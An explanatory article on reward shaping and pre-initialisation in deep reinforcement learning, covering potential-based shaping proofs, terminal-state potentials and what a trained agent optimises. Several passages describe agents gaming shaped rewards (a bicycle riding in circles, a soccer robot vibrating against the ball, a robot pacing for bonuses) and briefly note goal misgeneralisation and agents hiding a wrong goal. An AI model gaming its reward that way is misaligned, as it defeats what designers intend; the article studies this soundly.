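# How reward shaping and pre-initialisation affect what deep reinforcement learning agents optimise

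## Rewards, starting policies and what it means to say an agent optimises something

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that acts, learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. When rewards are rare, learning from scratch can take impractically long, so designers commonly help in two ways. Reward shaping adds extra rewards for signs of progress. Pre-initialisation starts training from a network or table of values that already contains some knowledge, often from recorded human behaviour. Either method can make an otherwise impractical problem learnable, but it can also change what the trained agent does. Whether it changes what the agent *optimises* is harder to say, partly because people use that word for at least three different things.

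### States, actions and returns

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to reach a door fifteen steps away through a cluttered office. A state describes the robot's situation at one moment, including its position, the direction it faces and where the furniture is. An action is a move it can make. Its policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the robot enters a new state and the training program computes a reward. The task reward scores the task itself. In the simplest design, it is 1 when the robot reaches the door and 0 otherwise.

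One attempt, from the start to the door or the time limit, makes an episode. The return is the sum of the episode's rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). A shorter route to the same reward therefore has a slightly higher return. At γ = 0, only the next reward would count.

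The value function gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows a particular policy. The Q-function gives the expected return when the agent takes a particular action in a state and then follows the policy. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, so which policy is optimal depends on the reward and discount factor the designer chose.

### How training changes behaviour

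Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what the robot has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions available there, and η is the learning rate. The robot mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally moves at random so that it keeps trying alternatives. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and η is 0.5. The first time the robot goes through the door, the estimate for that last move rises to 0.5. The next time it takes the move just before that one, the estimate for the earlier move rises to about 0.25. The increases spread backwards from the door one step at a time. In large problems a neural network replaces the table.

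Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The robot runs a batch of episodes, and the algorithm works out whether each action led to a better or worse outcome than expected. It then changes the network's weights to make the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so. The expected outcome usually comes from a second network, the critic, which learns the value function alongside the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method of this kind, discourages large changes to the policy, because the batch came from the old policy and is a poor guide to a very different one. PPO compares each action's new probability with its old one and stops pushing the ratio further once it has moved past a set margin, often 20%.

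### Why a random policy learns so little from a sparse reward

A sparse reward arrives rarely, often only at the end of an episode, while a dense reward arrives at most steps. The robot's task reward is sparse. Suppose a robot moving at random reaches the door in one episode out of 10,000. A batch of 100 episodes then has about a 1% chance of containing a success. Without a success in the batch, Q-learning replaces zeros with zeros, and PPO compares identical returns. Cho and Tran (2026) prove more generally, in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, that the policy gradient shrinks towards zero as rewards become sparser.

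Language models have the same problem. GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of answers to one question and scores each against the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, the method has no reward signal. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses this case by giving the model hints.

A reward may be called sparse because few actions lead to it or because it comes only after a long sequence of actions. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate these two difficulties in a model simple enough to solve by hand. An agent picks a series of velocities and earns a large reward only if it finishes near a target. Learning time rises steeply with the distance between the starting policy's endpoint and the target, but hardly changes with the number of time steps. Their formula implies that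 a policy whose endpoint starts six target-widths from the target needs several thousand times as long to learn as one that starts four widths away.

The model is linear and gives each time step its own parameters, so we shouldn't expect those ratios from a real robot. Vastola and Rajan also find that when the situation varies enough from episode to episode, the slowdown becomes polynomial, which is much milder than exponential. The model still suggests why both aids work. A dense reward in effect widens the target, and a good starting policy begins closer to it.

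### A bonus for progress, or a start from human driving

If the robot also earns 0.1 for every step that brings it closer to the door, even a random policy earns something in nearly every episode, and moves toward the door score better than moves away from it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) includes similar designs among its comparisons for robot arms: a sparse reward of 1 for reaching a goal state and, for its kitchen tasks, a dense reward that adds up the negative distances from gripper to handle and from object to target. According to the paper, dense rewards like this speed up learning but risk a sub-optimal policy.

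The door robot shows how that can happen. If a step away from the door carries no penalty, the robot can alternate between stepping forward and stepping back, earning 0.1 every second step. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, this gives a discounted return of about 5.0, compared with about 2.3 for going straight to the door, bonuses included. A competent learning algorithm may well learn to pace instead of reaching the door. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) describes the same problem for agents in grid mazes, which may learn to circle and collect the bonus. The next section derives a form of bonus that provably leaves the best policies unchanged.

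Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy make the more general point in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's ends with their beliefs about the means. For example, getting closer to a door is only a means of reaching it, but once the reward includes a term for getting closer, the learning algorithm treats that as an end.

The other aid changes the starting policy and leaves the reward unchanged. In behaviour cloning, a person drives the robot to the door a few hundred times, and supervised learning trains the network to copy the recorded action in each state. Reinforcement learning then starts from this cloned policy, which already reaches the door often enough for the sparse reward to be useful. The policy also copies the driver's habits. If the driver always went round the left side of the big table, the robot may never try the right side, and so never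 learn that it is shorter.

Designers often combine reward shaping with a pretrained starting policy. *DenseReward* (2026), for example, starts PPO from π₀, a pretrained robot model that has already had supervised training on the benchmark's data, and adds a dense progress signal to the simulator's sparse success reward. When both are introduced at once, an improvement in performance does not by itself show which of them helped. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on the table-top game Klask, makes it easier to tell by running all four combinations of a random or cloned starting policy with a sparse or dense reward.

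### What the starting knowledge can consist of

Behaviour cloning is only one form of pre-initialisation. The forms differ in how much they carry over into training and in how directly what they carry over affects the agent's choice of action.

- Initial Q-values: the designer fills in the table before training, for instance with higher numbers nearer the door. With a table, this can amount to a kind of reward shaping, which a later section takes up.
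- Behaviour cloning: the network starts with a complete policy for the task, as good or bad as the people it copies.
- A general pretrained model: a language model, or a robot model like π₀, brings abilities and tendencies from a great deal of data that had nothing to do with the present task.
- Weights from an earlier run: the robot may have trained in another office, or under an older reward. In the second case it starts with habits that the current reward never encouraged.
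- Perception layers only: the designer keeps the part of a network that turns camera images into useful features and learns the choice of actions afresh.

The last form need not favour any particular action. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) reports a test in a five-room environment with a dense distance reward. Pretraining gave no significant advantage when the agent received its position as a simple code, but transferring the pretrained image encoder sped up learning substantially when the agent received pixels. The researchers have yet to separate the encoder's contribution from the policy's, so this result is only suggestive. It does show that starting from a pretrained network can mean quite different interventions.

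### Three meanings of "what the agent optimises"

In the most literal sense, an agent optimises the reward computed in training, which is the task reward plus any shaping reward, minus any KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In this sense, the progress bonus changes what the robot optimises as soon as the designer adds it. Human driving data does not, unless the designer also adds a KL penalty that keeps the robot close to its starting policy.

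A second meaning is the designer's objective. The designer of the door robot presumably wants it to arrive without knocking over a vase, but the task reward omits vases even before anyone adds an aid. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses a robot that moves a mug to illustrate three kinds of specification. The "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place in good time with nothing broken. The "design specification" is the formula in the program, perhaps a reward for keeping clear of objects and penalties for slowness and misplacement. The "revealed specification" is what the robot does. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the mismatch between what the designer really wants and the substitute a system learns from, which here is the training reward.

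The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal for its own sake. It says reward instead "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, a reward for picking up litter strengthens whatever routines recognise litter and go after it. If that is right, we cannot simply treat the reward function as the trained agent's goal. The argument looks less secure for language models. Their starting policies have already learned about rewards from text, so reinforcement learning could strengthen an existing tendency to seek reward.

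A third meaning of "what an agent optimises" is the goal that best predicts the trained policy's behaviour in new situations. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour. For each attainable level of success at a candidate goal, it takes the most random policy that achieves that level. It then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour. The goal's score is the average log-probability that this policy assigns to the agent's actions, minus the average under uniform guessing.

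MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that must go left or right to find cheese and chooses correctly 80% of the time. The best prediction of its choice scores −0.50 and a coin-flip prediction scores −0.69, so the mouse's score for the goal of getting the cheese is the difference, 0.19. The maximum for a single two-way choice is 0.69. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets this score, but so does one that always runs away from it, which MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge is odd.

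The words "in new situations" are needed because several goals can fit an agent's training behaviour equally well. Suppose a green exit sign hangs over the door in every training office. "Reach the door" and "reach the sign" then predict the same moves and score the same, however much training data there is. An office with the sign on the wrong wall would distinguish them. A robot that drives competently to the sign in that office has undergone goal misgeneralisation, which a later section covers.

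### Which evidence bears on which meaning

The program and its logs are enough to determine what reward was computed in training. A designer who logs each term separately can see how much of the total came from the progress bonus. A rising reward curve means that the policy is earning more of that total, and the pacing robot's curve would also be very good.

Evidence about whether an agent achieves the designer's objective has to come from outside the reward. Somebody must count how often the agent reaches the door, watch recordings, and check whether it broke the vase. Switching off the bonus during evaluation helps, but this measures only the task reward, so it still misses anything the task reward leaves out.

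Either kind of score gives little information about the goal that predicts an agent's behaviour, because different policies can earn similar scores. In *EASE-KV* (2026), two versions of a system that learns how to allocate memory reached similar accuracy while mostly choosing different actions. One pre-initialised version reached 75.5% accuracy and put 85% of its actions at 0, while a version trained from scratch reached 73.5% and put 81% of its actions at −4.

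Tests in which candidate goals call for different actions help show what an agent optimises. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to walk to a goal square on a grid. In some grids they left a key with no door for it to open. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, which success rates alone would not have shown.

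Behavioural tests have limits, so Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to read the model's internal activations. An agent that fails to reach a goal may simply lack the ability, and one with the wrong goal may behave well because that serves it for now. They cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can design the environments and the agent optimises and generalises perfectly, which trained networks do not.

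*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, from behaviour or from internals. That is a serious objection for anyone trying to find out what an agent really wants. It has less force against the narrower question of whether "door" or "sign" better predicts where the robot will go in the next hundred offices, although the answer still depends on which goals researchers compare and which offices they build.

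## Theory: when an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had an agent learn simultaneously to balance a simulated bicycle and to ride it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In the first experiments, the agent received a bonus for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation that their reward function rewarded this behaviour. The agent received the bonus on the half of each circle that approached the goal and no penalty on the other half.

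*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reported a similar failure in a soccer-playing robot. The robot earned a bonus for touching the ball, presumably because a player has to reach the ball before scoring. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it again with each vibration.

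Both agents had learned well, in that they had found a way to get more reward than they would have from doing the task itself. Making the bonus smaller is the obvious remedy, but Parr (2024) warns in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, that balancing the sizes of the rewards is tricky in practice. Ng and his colleagues found a rule for the form of the bonus that makes this balancing unnecessary.

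### A loop with three states

Three states are enough to reproduce the bicycle's problem. An agent starts in A. It can move between A and B, and from B it can step into the goal G, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1, for entering G. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the goal has a return of 0.9, because the reward comes on the second step.

Now add a bonus of 0.3 for each arrival at B from A. Finishing is then worth 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. An agent that shuttles between A and B for ever collects the bonus on every second step:

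0.3 + 0.9² × 0.3 + 0.9⁴ × 0.3 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.3 / 0.19 ≈ 1.58

The best policy under this reward never enters the goal, but a small enough bonus would have done no harm. For a bonus of size b, looping beats finishing when b/0.19 is more than b + 0.9, which happens once b exceeds about 0.21. A designer who saw no problem at 0.2 might raise the bonus to 0.25 to speed up learning and get an agent that never finishes. The threshold also depends on the discount factor, and drops to about 0.02 at the more common setting of 0.99.

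### Charging for the way back

The remedy is to charge the agent for leaving a good state as well as paying it for arriving. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

We can picture the potential as height on a landscape: the agent earns something for climbing and pays for going down. Suppose A and G have potential 0 and B has potential 0.3. The rewards for the three possible moves become:

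| Move | Task reward | With a bonus of 0.3 at B | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| B to G | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

A lap from A to B and back now earns 0.27 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0. Finishing earns 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.9, the same as without the added reward. Even a very large potential would not change these totals. If B had potential 100, the agent would receive 90 for arriving there and lose 100 for leaving, but a lap would still earn 0 and finishing would still earn 0.9.

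The 1999 theorem generalises the example to all Markov decision processes, which are problems where the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Adding a shaping reward of the form above to any such problem leaves its set of optimal policies unchanged.

The proof is short. Take any path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted shaping rewards over the first T steps. The potential of s₁ comes in twice, as +γΦ(s₁) when the agent arrives and as −γΦ(s₁) when it leaves one step later, so it cancels. The same happens to every state in between, and only the two ends of the sum survive:

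F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻¹F(sᵀ₋₁, sᵀ) = γᵀΦ(sᵀ) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. If the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

If the example starts in B, finishing earns 0.7 instead of 1, and looping for ever earns −0.3 instead of 0. Both returns shift down by 0.3, the potential of B.

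*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that, with discounting, it is not quite right to say that a cycle earns no shaping reward, as the theorem is sometimes summarised. Single steps around a cycle may earn a large shaping reward, but the agent cannot raise its total by going round again.

Klassen extends the guarantee to nearly optimal policies. Since the shift in return is the same for every policy, a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return under the shaped reward also falls 0.1 short under the task reward.

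Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave out the discount factor in the formula. Suppose B has potential 3 and the designer adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor, to the reward of an agent that discounts at 0.9. Arriving at B adds 3. Going back subtracts 3 one step later, which discounting reduces to 2.7. Each lap therefore gains 0.3, and the returns are again 1.58 for looping and 1.2 for finishing.

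Khabibullaev and Dandekar analyse the opposite mismatch, in which the bonus includes a discount factor of 0.99 but the rewards are summed without discounting. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, this leaves a small positive amount at every step, which grows with the agent's distance from the goal. Their maze episodes can last 324 steps, over which these amounts can add up to 3.24 times the largest scaled distance.

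### What "necessary" means

The second half of the theorem is that the potential-based form is also necessary. Even so, a bonus without this form does not always change the best policy. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.1 for arriving at B is not potential-based, but the best policy is still to finish.

That bonus is harmless only because the reward for reaching the goal is large enough. If entering G earned 0.4 instead of 1, looping would be worth 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.53 and finishing 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46. Someone who knew only the bonus could not tell whether it was harmless. "Necessary" in the theorem means that any bonus without the potential-based form makes a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. Ng and colleagues say that other changes may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the problem.

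Designers usually know something about the problem, and many use that knowledge to shape rewards freely, but they then have to check for themselves whether the added reward changes the best policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, acknowledges that its generated rewards aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, partly because they can include penalties for standing still. It also distinguishes two common designs, a bonus given on every step and a milestone bonus given only once. The per-step bonus can favour long episodes and delay finishing. A milestone bonus can't accumulate in this way, but it may still change the preferred route. The door robot from the previous section, for example, might detour through the kitchen if the kitchen counted as a milestone.

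### Where an episode stops

In the proof, T goes to infinity, but most training runs use finite episodes, where the term γᵀΦ(sᵀ) doesn't necessarily vanish.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states in which shaping changes the best policy. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to the first terminal state and earns 0, and another leads to the second and earns 100, so the agent should choose the second. If the first terminal state has a potential of 1000 and the second a potential of 10, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the first terminal state for any discount factor γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

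This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, because the difference comes from what happens after the episode ends. In a problem that never stops, an agent in the first terminal state would stay there and receive a shaping penalty of (1 − γ) × 1000 on every later step. The discounted sum of those penalties exactly equals what the agent gained by arriving. If the episode ends on arrival, the agent keeps that gain because the penalties never occur.

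Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends in fixes this. The last shaping reward then subtracts whatever potential the agent had built up, so the two endings in the example are worth 0 and 100 again. Grześ's earlier idea of giving no shaping reward on the last step does not work, because it only moves the problem to the states just before the terminal ones, whose potentials may differ just as much.

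The rule also applies to time limits. If an episode stops after 200 steps, the agent's final state counts as terminal for that episode, so its potential should be zero. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

Ignoring time limits does more harm when episodes are shorter. With the 324-step limit and discount factor that Khabibullaev and Dandekar use, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential. With a 50-step limit, it could be 60%.

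### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, perhaps because the agent's own estimates have improved. Earlier proofs assumed that a state's potential stays the same. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed that assumption. Their shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent was in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The sum telescopes as before, because the potential that the agent earns on arriving in a state is the same number that it pays on leaving.

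This works because, when the agent leaves a state, the added reward subtracts the potential that the state had when the agent arrived. Suppose a program instead rewards the agent for arriving at B using a potential of 0.5, lowers the potential to 0.3, and then subtracts 0.3 when the agent leaves. A lap from A then gives a net gain of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the potential later went back up to 0.5, the agent could repeat the gain. A rule that lowers a state's potential after each visit to encourage exploration could easily produce this error.

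*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to keep improving a potential throughout training, and it also sets the potential to zero at terminal states.

Bahrpeyma describes how modern training programs can lose the guarantee. Many store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it again much later. If the program updates the arrival potential but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential preserves the guarantee for any one version of the potential. But as the potential changes, the agent works on a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it learns from them.

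When the potential depends on the learner's own weights or current policy, the guarantee applies to a much larger problem whose state includes those weights. Bahrpeyma cautions against claiming that the guarantee carries over to the original problem.

Devlin and Kudenko also show that when several agents learn together, the shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Grześ shows that non-zero potentials at the end of an episode can create a new equilibrium, so the rule about endings applies here too.

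### Turning an ordinary bonus into a potential

Designers often know which actions they want to encourage without knowing how promising each state is. Advice such as "go right or down" is easy to write as a bonus but harder to write as a potential, and a natural attempt can penalise the action it was meant to encourage. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) considers potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. If the designer gives the favoured action a potential of 1 and everything else 0, an agent that takes the action moves from 1 to 0 and receives a penalty of 1.

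Their method learns the potential instead. Alongside its main Q-function, the agent learns a second one, Φ, for which the reward is the negative of the designer's bonus. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −bonus + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging shows that the difference in potentials, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals the designer's bonus. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried this in a 20-by-20 grid that simplifies the bicycle problem. An agent that received the bonus directly found a loop and got worse at reaching the goal during training, while an agent that received the converted bonus learned to reach it.

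Their claim that the method always preserves the best policy was wrong. A potential that depends on the action shifts the values of different actions by different amounts, which can change their ranking. Harutyunyan and colleagues started the potential at zero, which removes the shift on the first step, but the shift returns once the potential moves away from zero. Forbes and colleagues credit the correction to Behboudian and co-workers, who proved in 2022 that the method preserves the best policy only for the first action of a trajectory. Behboudian's group proposed fading the bonus to zero during training. This restores the original problem, but the agent then trains without the bonus for part of the time.

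Curiosity rewards are harder to convert to a potential-based form. An agent receives them for reaching situations that a prediction network gets wrong, and the network keeps learning, so the reward depends on much more than the current step. They can also distract the agent. In the well-known "noisy TV" problem, an agent kept watching a screen of random images because it could never predict the next one. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced a conversion method called potential-based intrinsic motivation, or PBIM.

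It starts from an observation about sums. Write F(t) for the curiosity reward at step t, and U(t) for the discounted total of curiosity rewards from step t to the end of the episode. Then U(t) = F(t) + γU(t+1), which we can rearrange as

F(t) = γ(−U(t+1)) − (−U(t))

Any stream of rewards therefore has the potential-based form, with −U(t) as the potential. The proof of invariance still fails, because the potential at the start is minus the total curiosity reward of the episode, which depends on what the agent does later. PBIM fixes this by changing the potential at the final step so that the whole sum is zero.

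In effect, the agent receives its curiosity rewards as usual, and their total is subtracted at the last step. If there is no discounting and the rewards were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the last step subtracts 1. Halfway through the episode, the amount to be subtracted for past rewards is already fixed, and any further curiosity reward will cancel out, so neither affects which action is best. This argument requires that later actions cannot change the rewards the agent has already received. Most "empowerment" rewards don't meet this requirement, because they depend on how much influence the agent's future actions could have.

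Subtracting all the added reward at once may make learning harder, so the longer version of Forbes and colleagues' paper introduces Generalized Reward Matching, which lets the designer choose when to subtract each reward. The best policy is guaranteed to stay the same as long as each added reward is subtracted in full before the episode ends, and no earlier than the agent receives it.

A later method by the same group works without a fixed schedule. According to Bahrpeyma, it compares the agent's current estimates of task value and curiosity value, and corrects the bonus only where the bonus would rank a worse action above a better one. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, this method kept the benefit of curiosity, while the earlier corrections did no better than unshaped exploration. Its guarantee is weaker in that it depends on the training algorithm settling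 on stable policies, and the program has to work from estimated values that may be wrong.

### Other harmless changes to a reward

Potential-based shaping is one of several ways to change a reward without changing the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues them to find out how much can be learned about a reward function from behaviour. A designer can also use the catalogue to check which changes are safe for which kind of learner.

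The simplest change that leaves the best policy unchanged is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. For example, if a step towards the goal succeeds 80% of the time and earns 1 when it does, a reward of 0.8 for every attempt has the same expected value. This equivalence holds only while the success rate is 80%. In a building with slippery floors, steps would succeed less often, and the two rewards would have different expected values.

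The broadest class in the catalogue contains every change that keeps the same actions optimal. Skalse and colleagues define it by a test. There must be some assignment of values to states, Ψ, such that for every action

expected (new reward + γΨ(next state)) ≤ Ψ(current state)

with equality for the originally optimal actions and no others. The bonus of 0.1 in the three-state example passes. Take Ψ(G) = 0, Ψ(B) = 1 and Ψ(A) = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Stepping from B to G gives exactly 1. Going back to A gives 0.9, which is less than 1, as the test requires. With a bonus of 0.3, Ψ(A) becomes 1.2 and going back gives 1.08, so the test fails. The two cases part at the same bonus of 0.21 as before.

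Running this test on a real problem requires already knowing the optimal actions, so the test is more useful for analysis than for design. Potential-based shaping does not require this knowledge, which is its main practical advantage.

The catalogue also shows that a change may be harmless for one kind of agent but not for another. Many algorithms keep some randomness in the policy, choosing better actions more often but not always choosing the best. One standard model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × advantage). The advantage is the action's value minus the value of the best available action, so it is zero or negative, and a larger β makes the agent favour the best action more strongly. With β = 10 and two actions whose values differ by 0.1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time. Doubling all rewards raises this to 88%, so the policy changes even though the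 best action stays the same.

Potential-based shaping passes this stricter test because it shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, which preserves the differences between actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that for this model, and for a related one that rewards randomness directly, potential-based shaping and moving reward between outcomes are the only changes that always leave the policy unchanged.

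### Speed, imperfect learners and wrong task rewards

All these results compare how good policies are, but they don't cover how quickly an agent will find a good one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that a bad potential from a language model leaves the best policy unchanged but can slow learning by any amount, because it can steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

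At the other extreme, the ideal potential is the optimal value function. In the three-state example, this means 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0 for G. Moving from A to B then gives a reward of 0, as does moving from B to G, while going back from B to A gives −0.19. The agent can identify the wrong move from the immediate reward alone. A designer who knew these values would have little need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a guess at them. Klassen describes one from the 1999 experiments, in a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise in a random one. The potential was minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8.

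A sensible potential can still mislead an agent early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar analyse a maze where falling into lava ends the episode. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that it starts at −1. Terminal states must have potential zero, so when an agent halfway to the goal steps into the lava, the potential rises from −0.5 to 0 and the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.5. A good step towards the goal gives at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so only the task reward separates the two outcomes, and an agent that has never reached the goal has had no chance to learn that difference.

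In theory, adding a constant to every non-terminal potential would change these step-by-step rewards but not the order of the policies. In deep reinforcement learning, however, Bahrpeyma reports that the constant measurably affects how well shaping works. The reason probably involves the network's starting values. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a table-based learner, potential-based shaping has the same effect as a different set of starting values, as the next section explains.

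Even a terrible potential leaves the best policy unchanged, and Parr takes some comfort in the fact that this limits the damage. This holds for an agent that eventually finds the best policy, but deep reinforcement learning agents often stop well short of it, because the training budget runs out or small changes to the network no longer help. An agent trained with shaping may then stop at a quite different policy from one trained without it, even though their rewards rank all policies in the same order. For example, an agent in the lava maze that stops early may well have learned to jump into the lava.

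The theorem also takes the task reward as given. If the soccer robot's task reward had itself been one point per touch, potential-based shaping would have kept the vibrating optimal, and a good potential would have helped the robot discover it sooner. The door robot's task reward leaves out the vase, and no choice of potential can correct that omission.

Some systems have no separate task reward to preserve. Bahrpeyma distinguishes adding a bonus to the task reward from replacing the task reward, as developers do when they train a language model against a reward model learned from human preferences. Policy invariance has no meaning for a replacement reward unless someone proves a link between that reward and the original task.

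## Theory: how a starting point can act like a reward

Instead of adding a potential-based shaping reward, a designer can write the potentials into the agent's table of values before training. Wiewiora proved that this pre-initialisation produces exactly the same updates as the shaping reward for Q-learning with a table. The two methods match less closely with neural networks. Initialising the policy instead of the values affects which actions the agent tries, but it doesn't change the objective unless the designer also penalises the agent for moving away from the starting policy.

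### Two learners with the same updates

Wiewiora compares two learners. The first starts from some table of action values Q₀ and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second receives no shaping reward, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s), which raises the initial value of every action in a state by that state's potential.

Take states A and B from the previous section, with potentials 0 and 0.3, a discount factor of 0.9 and Q₀ equal to zero everywhere. Both learners move from A to B and earn no task reward. Their Q-learning errors (reward plus discounted best next value, minus the old estimate) are:

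First learner: 0.27 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.27

Second learner: 0 + 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27

With a learning rate of 0.5, both learners raise their estimate for this move by 0.135. If both then go back to A, the first learner's error is −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.135 − 0 and the second's is 0 + 0.9 × 0.135 − 0.3, so both are about −0.18. The 0.3 is subtracted from the first learner's error as a penalty for leaving B, and from the second's because its old estimate was 0.3 too high.

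The general proof uses induction to show that two learners with the same experience change every entry in their tables by the same amount. This is true before training, when neither table has changed. Suppose it is true up to some step. Each entry in the second table is then still higher than the matching entry in the first by the potential of its state. On the next step, the second learner's discounted best next value is higher by γΦ(s′) and its old estimate is higher by Φ(s). Together these add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its error, which is the same amount that the shaping reward adds to the first learner's error. The errors are therefore equal, so both learners make the same change on that step too.

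The result holds only if both learners have the same experience, so they must choose actions in the same way. Their tables always differ by the potential, which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that depends only on differences between values therefore gives the same action probabilities for both tables. Such rules include always taking the best action, taking it with occasional random moves, and the usual softmax rule. A learner that chose actions in proportion to their values would behave differently. With values of 1 and 2, it would pick the better action 67% of the time, but only 52% after 10 was added to both.

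The equivalence gives another way to understand the invariance theorem. Table-based Q-learning reaches the same final values from any starting table, as long as it keeps trying every action and lowers its learning rate suitably, so a potential acts as a first guess that experience eventually overwrites. The equivalence also holds for Sarsa and similar methods, but only if the potential is fixed. Potentials that change during training can still preserve the best policy, but Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that no single change to the starting table reproduces the effect of these potentials.

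### Why a perfect potential can fail

If shaping is a way of choosing the starting table, bad shaping can do as much harm as a bad starting table. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, when the agent has to find a goal, starting values below the true ones can make the time to first reach it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting values reduce this to polynomial time, because every unsuccessful try lowers an optimistic estimate and the agent moves on to something it hasn't tried.

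Müller and Kudenko show that the starting value matters even with the ideal potential, the optimal value function. They trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose table entries all started at 1, or all at −1, did not learn the route within 100,000 steps. Agents starting at 0 soon succeeded but took much longer to do so reliably. Under this potential an optimal move earns 0, the same as the starting value, so in rarely visited states the agent could not distinguish a move it had learned was optimal from one it had never tried. Starting at 0.01 solved the problem.

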